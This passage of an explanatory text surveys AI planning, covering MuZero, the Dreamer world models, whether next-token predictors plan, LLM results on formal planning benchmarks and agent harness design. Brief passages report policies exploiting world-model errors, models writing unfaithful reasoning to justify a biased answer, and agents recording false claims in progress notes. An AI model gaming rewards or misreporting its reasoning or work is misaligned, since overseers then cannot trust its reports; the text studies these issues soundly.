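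AlphaZero uses Monte-Carlo tree search, which repeats three stages.

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in its tree. At each position it picks the move with the highest score, as described below.
2. *Expansion.* When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position. A neural network supplies a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result.
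3. *Backup.* The program adds the estimate to the running average of every move on the path and increases their visit counts.

The score in the selection stage is roughly

Q + 1.25 × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result of a move so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is its visit count, and N_total is the number of visits to all moves from that position. Suppose move A has 90 visits, Q = 0.6 and P = 0.7, while move B has 10 visits, Q = 0.5 and P = 0.3. A scores about 0.70 and B about 0.84, so the program looks at B next, although A has done better so far. As B's visits accumulate, its bonus shrinks, and it will keep getting visits only if its results are good.

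After 800 such simulations, the program chooses a move based on the visit counts. The network then trains to predict those counts and the final result of the game. As its suggestions improve, the searches that start from them produce better training examples.

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out the position after a move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero uses a learned model for all three. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the model's three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a hidden state, the second predicts the next hidden state and the reward for an action, and the third predicts move probabilities and the value. The hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen. Training uses the replay loss that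 Jiang analysed, with five recorded actions at a time, and also compares the model's predictions with search results and later outcomes.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also beat R2D2, the previous leading system, in 42 of 57 Atari video games, where learning from images without planning had worked best until then.

Looking ahead helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving as it searched for up to ten seconds per move, although its searches in training took only about a tenth of a second. In Atari, its scores levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and it played well with only one, which means following the network's suggestion directly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate for Atari and that the network had already learned much of what search could add. Search during training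 still mattered in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where a version that learned without it ended with a much lower score.

MuZero doesn't need the rules inside its search, but it does need a game that enforces them, accepts each move, returns the next screen, keeps score and restarts. Training for the main Atari results used 20 billion frames, over ten years of play at normal speed. The model also predicts a single next state for each action, so it can't properly represent chance. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method doesn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

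### Practising inside a world model

Dreamer, a series of systems developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses its world model mostly to give the agent practice. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. The model then generates 16-step sequences that start from moments in the agent's recorded experience. A network called the *actor* chooses the actions in these imagined sequences, and another, the *critic*, estimates the return beyond their end.

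The critic's training target combines short and long estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as:

Vₜ^λ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(zₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁^λ]

V(zₜ₊₁) is the critic's estimate for the next imagined state, and Vₜ₊₁^λ is the target calculated from the rest of the sequence. Suppose the immediate reward is 0, V(zₜ₊₁) is 0.4, and Vₜ₊₁^λ is 0.8. With γ = 0.997 and λ = 0.95, the target for zₜ is 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.8), or about 0.78. The critic learns to predict this number, and the actor learns to favour actions that lead to high targets.

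When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor without looking ahead. So it plans only in the sense that its policy was trained on predicted consequences.

The best-known test is collecting a diamond in Minecraft, a video game set in randomly generated worlds. Players must gather wood, make tools and mine iron before they can mine a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on the game found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time. None used recordings of human play.

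Rewards for 12 items on the way to the diamond helped the agents, as did an altered setting that made blocks easier to break. The discount rate suggests that these intermediate rewards mattered a lot. With γ = 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away, or 50 seconds of play, counts for about 5% of its value. A diamond 24,000 steps away, or 20 minutes of play, counts for about 5 × 10⁻³² of its value, which is effectively nothing. The 16-step imagined sequences cover less than a second. So an agent at the start of a game has almost no incentive to pursue the diamond itself, but it can learn to collect wood, then to make planks, and so on, because each of these items earns its own reward.

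Finding a diamond at some point in training is also much easier than finding one reliably. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) says DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally and suggests that DreamerV3's recurrent network may lack long-term memory.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play, without letting it play the game during training. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards on 20 tasks. Finally, it improved its policy by practising inside its own video-prediction model. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, fine-tuned to imitate the same recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11%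 of games.

A world model may need records of the player's key presses for only a small part of its training video. When the model had these records for 100 of the 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, its prediction quality improved by at least 85% as much as when it had them for all the video. If this also holds outside Minecraft, developers could train world models largely on ordinary video.

Dreamer 4 still relied on people for its subgoals. The recordings came with labels for events such as crafting an item, and during the test a fixed sequence of prompts set the agent's next task. The model's memory is also limited, because its context covers only 9.6 seconds. When people played inside the model, they completed 14 of 16 short tasks, but items in the inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time.

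Several newer systems report improvements over DreamerV3:

- *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) compares an agent called Mirror with published DreamerV3 results after about 10 million steps. Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of games, against 1.7%, although DreamerV3 had task rewards, simpler crafting controls and faster block breaking. Neither found a diamond.
- On Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game, *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* reports 69.66% of the possible reward after a million steps. DreamerV3 reached 53.2%, and humans 65.0%.
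- *Embodied Graph* (2026) reports that the prediction error of its world model stayed nearly stable over long imagined sequences, unlike DreamerV3's. This addresses the rollout errors that limit every method of this kind.

Training a policy inside a model adds a risk that *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls model exploitation. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, training pushes the policy towards that mistake. As an alternative, the tutorial describes using a learned model to plan when choosing each action, as MuZero does.

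*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tests whether simulating actions before choosing one helps agents that operate a computer. A language model predicts what each action would change on the screen. In one method, the agent proposes three actions and the model simulates each one three times. A scorer then rates each simulation ten times, for a total of 90 ratings per real action. Such predictions helped little when the agents already had tutorials for the task. A tutorial supplies a tested sequence of steps, so simulation may add little.

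### Why didn't success in games carry over directly?

Each method gets something from people or from its environment that an agent in an open setting may not have.

| Method | How it gets its model | Goal or feedback | Practice in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | People write all the rules | A stated goal | None |
| Dynamic programming | People supply every transition probability | A reward for every transition | None |
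| AlphaZero | The game's rules | Win, loss or draw | Many games against itself |
| MuZero | Learns from play | Game result or score | Up to 20 billion frames |
| DreamerV3 | Learns from play | Rewards for 12 items in Minecraft | 100 million steps in Minecraft |
| Dreamer 4 | Learns from 2,541 hours of recordings | Event labels and a fixed order of tasks | None |

Scheduling software has written rules, so it can test millions of factory schedules without moving a machine. Games have exact rules and a score, and they can be restarted at will. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that earlier planning methods couldn't be applied directly to robotics, industrial control or intelligent assistants because they depended on known rules or an accurate simulator.

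The rebooking agent has none of these in full. Nobody has written down how every airline's website responds to every click, and the rules change without notice. If the agent practised on real bookings for 100 million steps at three seconds each, it would need nine and a half years and would irreversibly cancel many tickets. The reward is also less clear than it is for obtaining a diamond. Whether a cheap flight that arrives at two in the morning counts as a success depends on the passenger.

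Learned world models reduce the need for written rules, but the other needs remain. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, says that learning from live interaction requires practical ways to explore, obtain rewards and reset, and that learning from imagined experience adds the problems of limited model coverage and prediction error. These needs can sometimes be met. The survey describes DayDreamer, which applies the Dreamer method to physical robots and keeps updating the model as they collect experience. Recordings can replace some live interaction, as they did for Dreamer 4, but Dreamer 4 was tested in the same game it had learned from, whereas a delivery van will meet roadworks, floods and vehicles that no recording contains.

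How much of this matters varies between open settings. Software development is unusually favourable because tests provide a reward and the agent can restart from a saved copy of the code, though neither is evidence that the program does what its users wanted.

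## Can a model trained to predict the next word plan?

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token of existing text. This training objective alone doesn't show that they can only imitate plans they have read. Some researchers have drawn that conclusion because the training procedure includes no search, stated goal or table of values, and they may be right about particular models.

### What the objective leaves open

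The training objective rewards accurate predictions, however the network makes them. Suppose a text lists the roads of a town, then a van's start and destination, then the shortest route between them. To predict the first road of that route reliably, a network has to work out at least enough of the route to know how it begins. For most other texts, guessing from the preceding words works nearly as well as working out what comes later.

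*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* gives the optimistic argument in its general form. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

For any planner, some next-token predictor would produce the same plans. But a given network may be too small to implement that predictor, or training may never find it.

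### A simple map that training fails to teach

In that paper, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan designed a task on which training does fail. The task uses a star-shaped map, with several arms that leave a central point and never meet. The model receives the roads in shuffled order, along with the centre and the place at the end of one arm, and has to write out the route from the centre to that place.

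Suppose the centre is 17, one arm runs 17 → 42 → 8 → 65, another runs 17 → 3 → 91 → 20, and the destination is 20. The correct output is 17, 3, 91, 20. The easy way to find it is to trace the roads backwards from 20, because only one road leads to each place.

In training, the network is given the correct answer up to the token it must predict, a practice called *teacher forcing*. Once it has the 3, it can find 91 by looking up the only road that leaves 3, and it can find 20 the same way. Neither lookup requires the destination, so the network has to look ahead only when choosing between 3 and 42.

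Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned the lookup, the only training signal left is whether the first step is right. To get that step right, the network must trace the whole arm backwards. A single wrong link makes the answer wrong, so the network gets no credit for partial progress, as with the lock that opens only after twenty correct presses.

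They trained a small transformer (the usual architecture for language models), the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 maps. The models learned the training maps perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, they did no better than picking an arm at random, which succeeds 20% of the time with five arms. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), which re-examines the task, points out that the failure occurred even with two arms of length five.

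Further experiments supported the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan started the models down a random arm, the models nearly always followed it to the end, whether or not it led to the destination. Training on routes written backwards from the destination largely solved the problem, even for models trained from scratch. Replacing the revealed part of the answer with uninformative placeholders also worked on some of the easier maps, where GPT-2 Large learned the later places on the route first. But on most maps, the models couldn't learn the task at all with placeholders.

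This failure shows that plentiful data and a perfect training score don't guarantee that a model has learned to look ahead. It differs from compounding error because the mistake comes at the first step, so higher accuracy at later steps wouldn't help. The architecture isn't the limit either, since the same networks learned the route when it ran backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that models trained on novels similarly learn to write contrived endings, but they call this a conjecture that would be hard to test.

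### Does a model choose its rhyme in advance?

Text on the internet is much more varied than star-shaped maps, and some models trained on it do look ahead. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have produced most of this line without planning the rhyme and picked a rhyming word only at the end.

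To find out, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable substitute for part of the network. It contains 30 million *features*, many of which become active for a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, "habit" became a more likely ending, and the middle of the line changed so that it no longer led up to a comparison. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" as the model wrote 25 other poems, the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, interventions worked only at the line break.

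Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the substitute model misses some of these features or the original model doesn't always plan. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a method that needs less compute on 23 open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They averaged each model's internal activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added a multiple of the difference at the end of a new first line. The second line then tended to rhyme with "pain". This result alone is weak evidence of planning, because the intervention may only make the model process the first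 line as if it ended with a different rhyme.

Another of their tests is more convincing. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. With no rhyme left to match, every model still produced a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the middle of the line must have been leading towards it. In answers to questions, steering also changed the words before the key noun. For example, a model steered from "eye" towards "heart" wrote "a" instead of "an" more often.

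In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models use the information at the line break. In the largest models of three families, a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the network's state there. They then replaced this state with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, because those models kept using the last word of the first line as they wrote. So a classifier can detect the coming rhyme in a state that has almost no effect on the output.

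These results show that a next-token predictor can prepare for a word it has yet to write. But the planned word in Ma and Rui's couplets came only about eight tokens after the line break, and rhyming doesn't require working out which steps must happen before others. A model that can steer a sentence towards "rabbit" may still fail to work out that the parcel must be in the van before the van leaves.

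### Why early tests went so badly

Formal planning problems test that second ability directly. PlanBench (Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2023) prompts a language model for a complete plan, then checks whether each action is possible and whether the plan reaches the goal. One of its domains is Blocksworld, the toy-block problem. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 steps, yet the language models of the time couldn't solve them reliably.

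Valmeekam and colleagues also renamed the actions and facts, for example by replacing "stack" with a meaningless word throughout the description. The rules stay the same, so a classical planner is unaffected. Early language models then failed almost completely, which suggested that they had been relying on familiar phrases about blocks. However, a person would also find the renamed problem harder, so a drop in score shows that meaningful names help, and only a near-total failure suggests that a system can't work from the rules.

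Training models specifically on planning problems hasn't settled whether next-token predictors can plan, either. PlanGPT, a next-token predictor modelled on GPT-2, was trained on 70,000 planning problems, with a separate model for each domain. Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier (2026) compared it with a classical planner in *A complementary study on PlanGPT* and concluded that it was no better than a greedy search.

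In 2024, the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and several colleagues proposed *LLM-Modulo*, in which a language model suggests plans and external verifiers check whether they are valid.

1. The language model proposes a plan, based on a description of the problem.
2. Verifiers test it against the rules. One might simulate each action, and another might check the budget.
3. If a verifier finds a fault, the system sends a description of it back to the model, which tries again.
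4. The system releases a plan only when every verifier accepts it.

When verifiers check each plan a model proposes, any plan they accept satisfies the rules they check, however unreliable the model is. But the system may run out of attempts before it finds such a plan, and a verifier can't detect violations of rules it wasn't given.

### What does written-out reasoning add?

Kambhampati and colleagues also made a theoretical argument, quoted by Maar and colleagues, that a language model can't be doing principled reasoning on its own because it spends a constant time on each token, however hard the problem. The argument is strong for a model that has to answer immediately, because general planning is PSPACE-complete and no fixed amount of work can solve problems of every size.

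Reasoning models don't have this fixed limit, because they make another pass through the network for each token of reasoning they write, and later passes can use what earlier ones produced. A model that writes 20,000 tokens before answering has made 20,000 passes.

Suppose block C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A model that answers immediately must work out the first move internally. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can write that A is stuck under C, that C should go on the table, and that all three blocks are then free. It can then put B on C, and A on B. Because the text records the current state at each step, the model only has to work out the next change.

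*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites theoretical results showing that transformers that write intermediate steps can express solutions to more problems than those that answer directly. Other results it cites show that some multi-step tasks a network can't learn from final answers become learnable when the training examples include each step. The star-shaped map fits this pattern, since writing the route backwards from the destination provides the intermediate steps needed to predict the first token. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach models to produce useful intermediate steps.

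Reasoning in text takes time and can contain mistakes, and providers limit its length. It also does not always reveal how the model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote a justification for it. In such cases, the answer probably shaped the written reasoning.

### Checked plans for 360 new tasks

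*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised 2026) provides the strongest evidence that language models have improved at formal planning. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Most were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

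Each model received the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. VAL, a standard plan checker, then tested the plan, which failed if it contained even one impossible action. Valid plans of any length counted. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. Among the classical planners, Scorpion Maidu did best with 234, followed by DecStar with 227 and LAMA with 204. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string and ran the tests again.

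| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
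| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliveries) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 89 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu led by 181 to 156, and in Rovers it solved almost twice as many tasks as Gemini. Using the best of the three classical planners in each domain would have solved 253 tasks, compared with Gemini's 245. Gemini's overall lead of 11 tasks is also small, given one attempt each. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with real ones, which is probably due to chance, since meaningless names seem unlikely to help. It is fairer to say that Gemini was about as good as the best planners on this selection of tasks than to say it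 was better.

Only a few years ago, language models couldn't reliably rearrange five blocks, but GPT-5 has produced a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem. If only one sequence of actions had been valid, a model equally accurate at every step would have needed about 99.96% accuracy per step to complete the plan half the time.

Corrêa and colleagues found that the models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers. This is sensible when any valid plan counts, but it needs no search, so part of the score reflects finding or remembering a good general procedure rather than searching through alternatives. In Sokoban, boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so a careless move may be permanent and a simple routine is less likely to work. The models did worse there, which fits the idea that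 they rely partly on such routines but doesn't prove it.

### Had the models seen these problems before?

The new tasks came from old, public domains. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, even with random names. For example, it might infer that a grid with movable objects had to be Sokoban. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

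Removing the names lowered Gemini's total only slightly, from 104 to 97 tasks in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the domains it couldn't identify. If recognition explained its success, the loss should have been much larger in the second group, so recalling a known domain can't be the main explanation. Gemini may still have learned useful general habits from thousands of published planning problems.

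Other models depended more on names. With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks, DeepSeek-R1 solved about 41% fewer, and GPT-4.1 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more reasoning for the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, and this extra computation apparently made up for the missing meaning.

The language models need far more computation than the classical planners, which ran on one processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory, more than a hundred times what each planner had. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. A delivery company with a correct PDDL description of its problem would have little reason to use a language model instead of a classical planner.

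### Is an external planner still useful?

One way to reduce computation is to use the language model once per domain instead of once per task. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (Stein, Hodel and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a Python program that should solve every task in a domain. It first writes the strategy in pseudocode. A language model follows the strategy on some practice tasks, VAL checks the resulting plans, and the model uses the errors to revise the strategy. It then writes and debugs the program.

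In a logistics domain, the model's first strategy was to drive a package to the airport and load it straight onto the plane. VAL rejected the plan because the package was still in the truck, and the model added an unloading step. The best version solved 82% of test tasks on average across 17 domains. In 14 of them, at least one of three runs produced a program that solved every test task. Stein and colleagues inspected those programs by hand and confirmed that they work for any task the domain's generator can create. Such a program can solve far larger problems than a model could solve in text, with almost no extra computation.

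Another approach is to have the language model write the PDDL and a classical planner find the plan. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four PlanBench datasets, including renamed Blocksworld. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49% of problems by itself and between 90% and 100% with the planner. Google's Gemini-3-flash already solved at least 96% by itself, so the planner could improve its results by at most four percentage points.

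GPT-5.4's low scores are weak evidence about how well newer models plan. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same datasets without a planner, so differences in how much each model reasoned before answering may account for much of the gap. The scoring was also imprecise. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched the official answer, and when it judged the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the success rate on one dataset varied by as much as 12 percentage points. Corrêa and colleagues avoided this problem by checking plans with VAL, but the newest model they tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither study covers the stronger models released later in 2026.

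Translating a problem into PDDL can also lower performance. On a hard set of Sokoban puzzles, Gemini-2.5-flash solved 78% by itself and 20% with the planner. The planner solves the problem as translated, so a translation error can cause failure on a task the model would have got right alone.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models handled small stacks and failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure didn't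 help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning has fundamental limits.

Critics objected that the test measured something else. The best-known objections came from Alex Lawsen, and one concerned output length. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. At ten tokens a move, ten disks require about 10,000 tokens, and fifteen disks about 328,000. The models had a limit of 64,000, so they couldn't have listed the solution for fifteen disks whatever their ability. The limit doesn't explain failures at ten disks, unless the models cut their answers short to save space.

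Lawsen also pointed out that some river-crossing puzzles in the test had no solution. With a boat for three, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs of travellers, yet the scoring counted every answer as a failure. Those results should be discarded. But the models also failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, while solving five-disk towers that take 31. Neither the output limit nor the impossible puzzles can explain that failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few examples of such crossings in training.

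Execution errors could also explain the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle drops suddenly even if the accuracy of each move stays constant.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.5% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 88% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 36% |

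A model that makes one error in 200 moves would seem to lose its ability between seven and ten disks, although its reasoning had not changed. In the running-sum experiments by Sinha and colleagues, models failed in this way even when they already had the plan. Execution errors would also explain why giving the models the procedure didn't help, since carrying it out was as hard as before. They don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew.

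Lawsen reported that models could write a short program that prints the moves for fifteen disks. This suggests they know the procedure, but the procedure appears in many textbooks, so the program is poor evidence that they can plan. Running the program is a more reliable way to get the moves than asking the model to list them.

Results from later models weakened the original conclusion further. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of their Tower of Hanoi problems by itself and 91% with a classical planner. GPT-5's valid plan of 1,729 steps is longer than the solution for ten disks. Shojaee and colleagues measured a real collapse in the models they tested, but it wasn't a permanent limit.

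### What remains weak or untested

Corrêa and colleagues didn't ask for shortest plans, and Gemini's method of putting every block on the table wastes moves whenever part of a tower is already right. They write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans, and that they know of no method that generates plans using only a language model and guarantees the shortest one.

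Language models are also not guaranteed to be sound or complete. A *sound* planner returns only valid plans, and a *complete* one finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. VAL can make a language model's output sound by rejecting bad plans, but nothing makes the model complete. If it fails to find a route for the van, the dispatcher can't tell whether the delivery is impossible or the model missed a route. If a classical planner searches every reachable state without finding a plan, it has proved that none exists.

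The eight domains also left out numeric planning, which tracks quantities such as the charge in the van's battery, and temporal planning, in which actions take time and can overlap. Corrêa and colleagues describe both as open challenges. A model that can load parcels in the right order may still be unable to schedule two vans so that they never need the same charger at once.

Many everyday goals don't come with a formal description. La Malfa and colleagues also used Google's Natural Plan benchmark, which states its tasks in ordinary language. One task is to plan a trip through several cities with a fixed number of days in each. GPT-5.4 scored 5% by itself and 3% with a planner. When they inspected the trip-planning tasks, La Malfa and colleagues found that the official answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only in the city of departure.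 A validator would accept either itinerary if it had the matching rule, so somebody still has to ask the traveller which rule she meant.

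## How is a language model turned into an agent that can work through many steps?

A language model only produces text. To rebook the passenger's journey, it needs a harness that sends its requests to the airline, gives it the replies and calls it again for the next step. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness and includes a basic harness of 90 lines.

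### One job, step by step

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness as three procedures. C builds the *context*, which is the text the model receives at each step. U carries out the model's action and records the result. T decides when to stop. Until T ends the run, the harness repeats:

cₜ = C(sₜ), aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ), (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the current state, including the history, files and remaining budget. The model samples its output aₜ from its probabilities π given the context cₜ, and oₜ is the observation that comes back.

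Suppose the passenger lands in Frankfurt too late for her connection and asks the agent to get her to Oslo before nine the next morning for at most €300.

1. *Instruction.* The harness builds a context from her request, her booking and descriptions of the available tools, which can search for flights, hold a seat, pay, cancel a ticket or send a message.
2. *Tool call.* The model outputs a flight search in a format that software can read, and the harness sends it to the airline.
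3. *Observation.* The airline returns two flights, the 19:10 through Copenhagen and the 20:30 through Stockholm. The harness adds them to the context and calls the model again.
4. *Failed action.* The model tries to hold a seat on the 19:10, but the airline replies that the fare has expired. The harness adds this error message to the context.
5. *Repair.* The model searches again. The 19:10 has now sold out, so the model holds a seat on the 20:30 for €260.
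6. *Check.* The model pays, then looks up the new booking to make sure it exists.
7. *Stop.* The model writes to the passenger without calling another tool, which the harness treats as the end of the job. The harness would also have stopped the run at a fixed limit, such as 50 steps.

The repair was possible because the harness passed the error on instead of crashing. The harness that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* handles errors this way and also detects loops. After five identical calls in a row, it adds a reminder to try something else, and after eight identical failing calls it ends the run.

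### What the parts of a harness are for

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to send it the history each time. On a long job, the history can outgrow the *context window*, the most text the model can process at once. Fan and colleagues tested three remedies: replacing old tool results with short placeholders, storing the originals so that the agent can look them up, and having the model summarise the oldest part of the history.

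They tested these methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With a context window of 32,000 tokens, the largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, solved 6.4% of the problems without compression and 55.6% with all three methods. With 128,000 tokens, the figures were 59.8% and 65.8%. Compression helped mainly by preventing runs from ending when the window filled up. The agents rarely looked up the stored originals, and having access to them didn't improve results.

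An agent can also keep notes in a file outside the context. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested this on 12-hour tasks by repeatedly starting a new session that read and updated a progress file. This often worked better than one continuing session, though not for every task and model. Starting a new session removes old mistakes from the transcript but keeps any false claims the agent wrote in its notes.

For large goals, a harness can prompt the model to divide the work into smaller tasks and keep a list of them. When Fan and colleagues added a plan that the model saw at every step and could update, the smallest model's success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without the plan, 69% of its runs ended before it edited any file. For the two strongest models, the plan made no clear difference to success but cut costs by about 30%, mostly by shortening the checks they made after editing.

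Better coordination of subtasks can improve an agent's performance on long tasks even when the agent gets no better at each subtask. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) compares two harnesses for playing open-world games, using the same models in both. The simpler harness gave each instruction a fixed amount of time. The full one checked whether the agent had finished, recorded its progress, and retried or replanned when necessary. Success on single instructions barely changed, from 81.2% to 85.0% on one benchmark and from 37.8% to 37.4% on another. Success on long tasks rose from 10.7% to 25.0%.

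Tests and independent checks can catch errors that the agent misses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the problem, with the harness, programming language and run length held constant. This may overstate the benefit of testing, because a run that is going well is more likely to reach a final test. The small verifier that Rahman and colleagues used to choose among attempts raised success on SWE-bench from 75.6% to 78.0%, a smaller gain than on terminal tasks.

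Even checking that the agent has submitted an answer can help. In a follow-up test by Wang and colleagues, adding this check to the harness raised one model's score on questions about long patient histories from 0.42 to 0.51.

### Why can't a checkpoint undo a payment?

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the agent's state, such as its transcript, files and running programs. If the agent overwrites its list of flights with nonsense, the harness can restore the earlier copy. But restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo a payment, which the bank and the airline have recorded, or a sent message, which is in someone else's inbox.

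Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can cause a second payment. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint just before step 6, the agent pays €260, and the program crashes. The restored transcript contains no payment, so the agent pays again. In experiments reported in *ACRFence* (2026), all 10 restored runs repeated an action that had already taken effect, while none of the 10 runs without a checkpoint did.

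Payment systems often prevent duplicates by giving each request an identifier and ignoring any repeat. Wang and colleagues point out in their study of failed runs that this may not work for agents, because the model writes the request again and may change its details. A harness could assign the identifier itself and keep a record of completed payments that a restore doesn't erase.

Another solution is *compensation*, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund. *Planarian* (2026) describes software that sits between an agent and outside services and prepares a compensating action for each supported call. Somebody has to write the rules for each service, and some actions have no inverse. An email can't be unsent, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes. The agent can send a correction, but the recipient may already have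 acted on the first message. Research on long-running agents rarely addresses recovery of any kind. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

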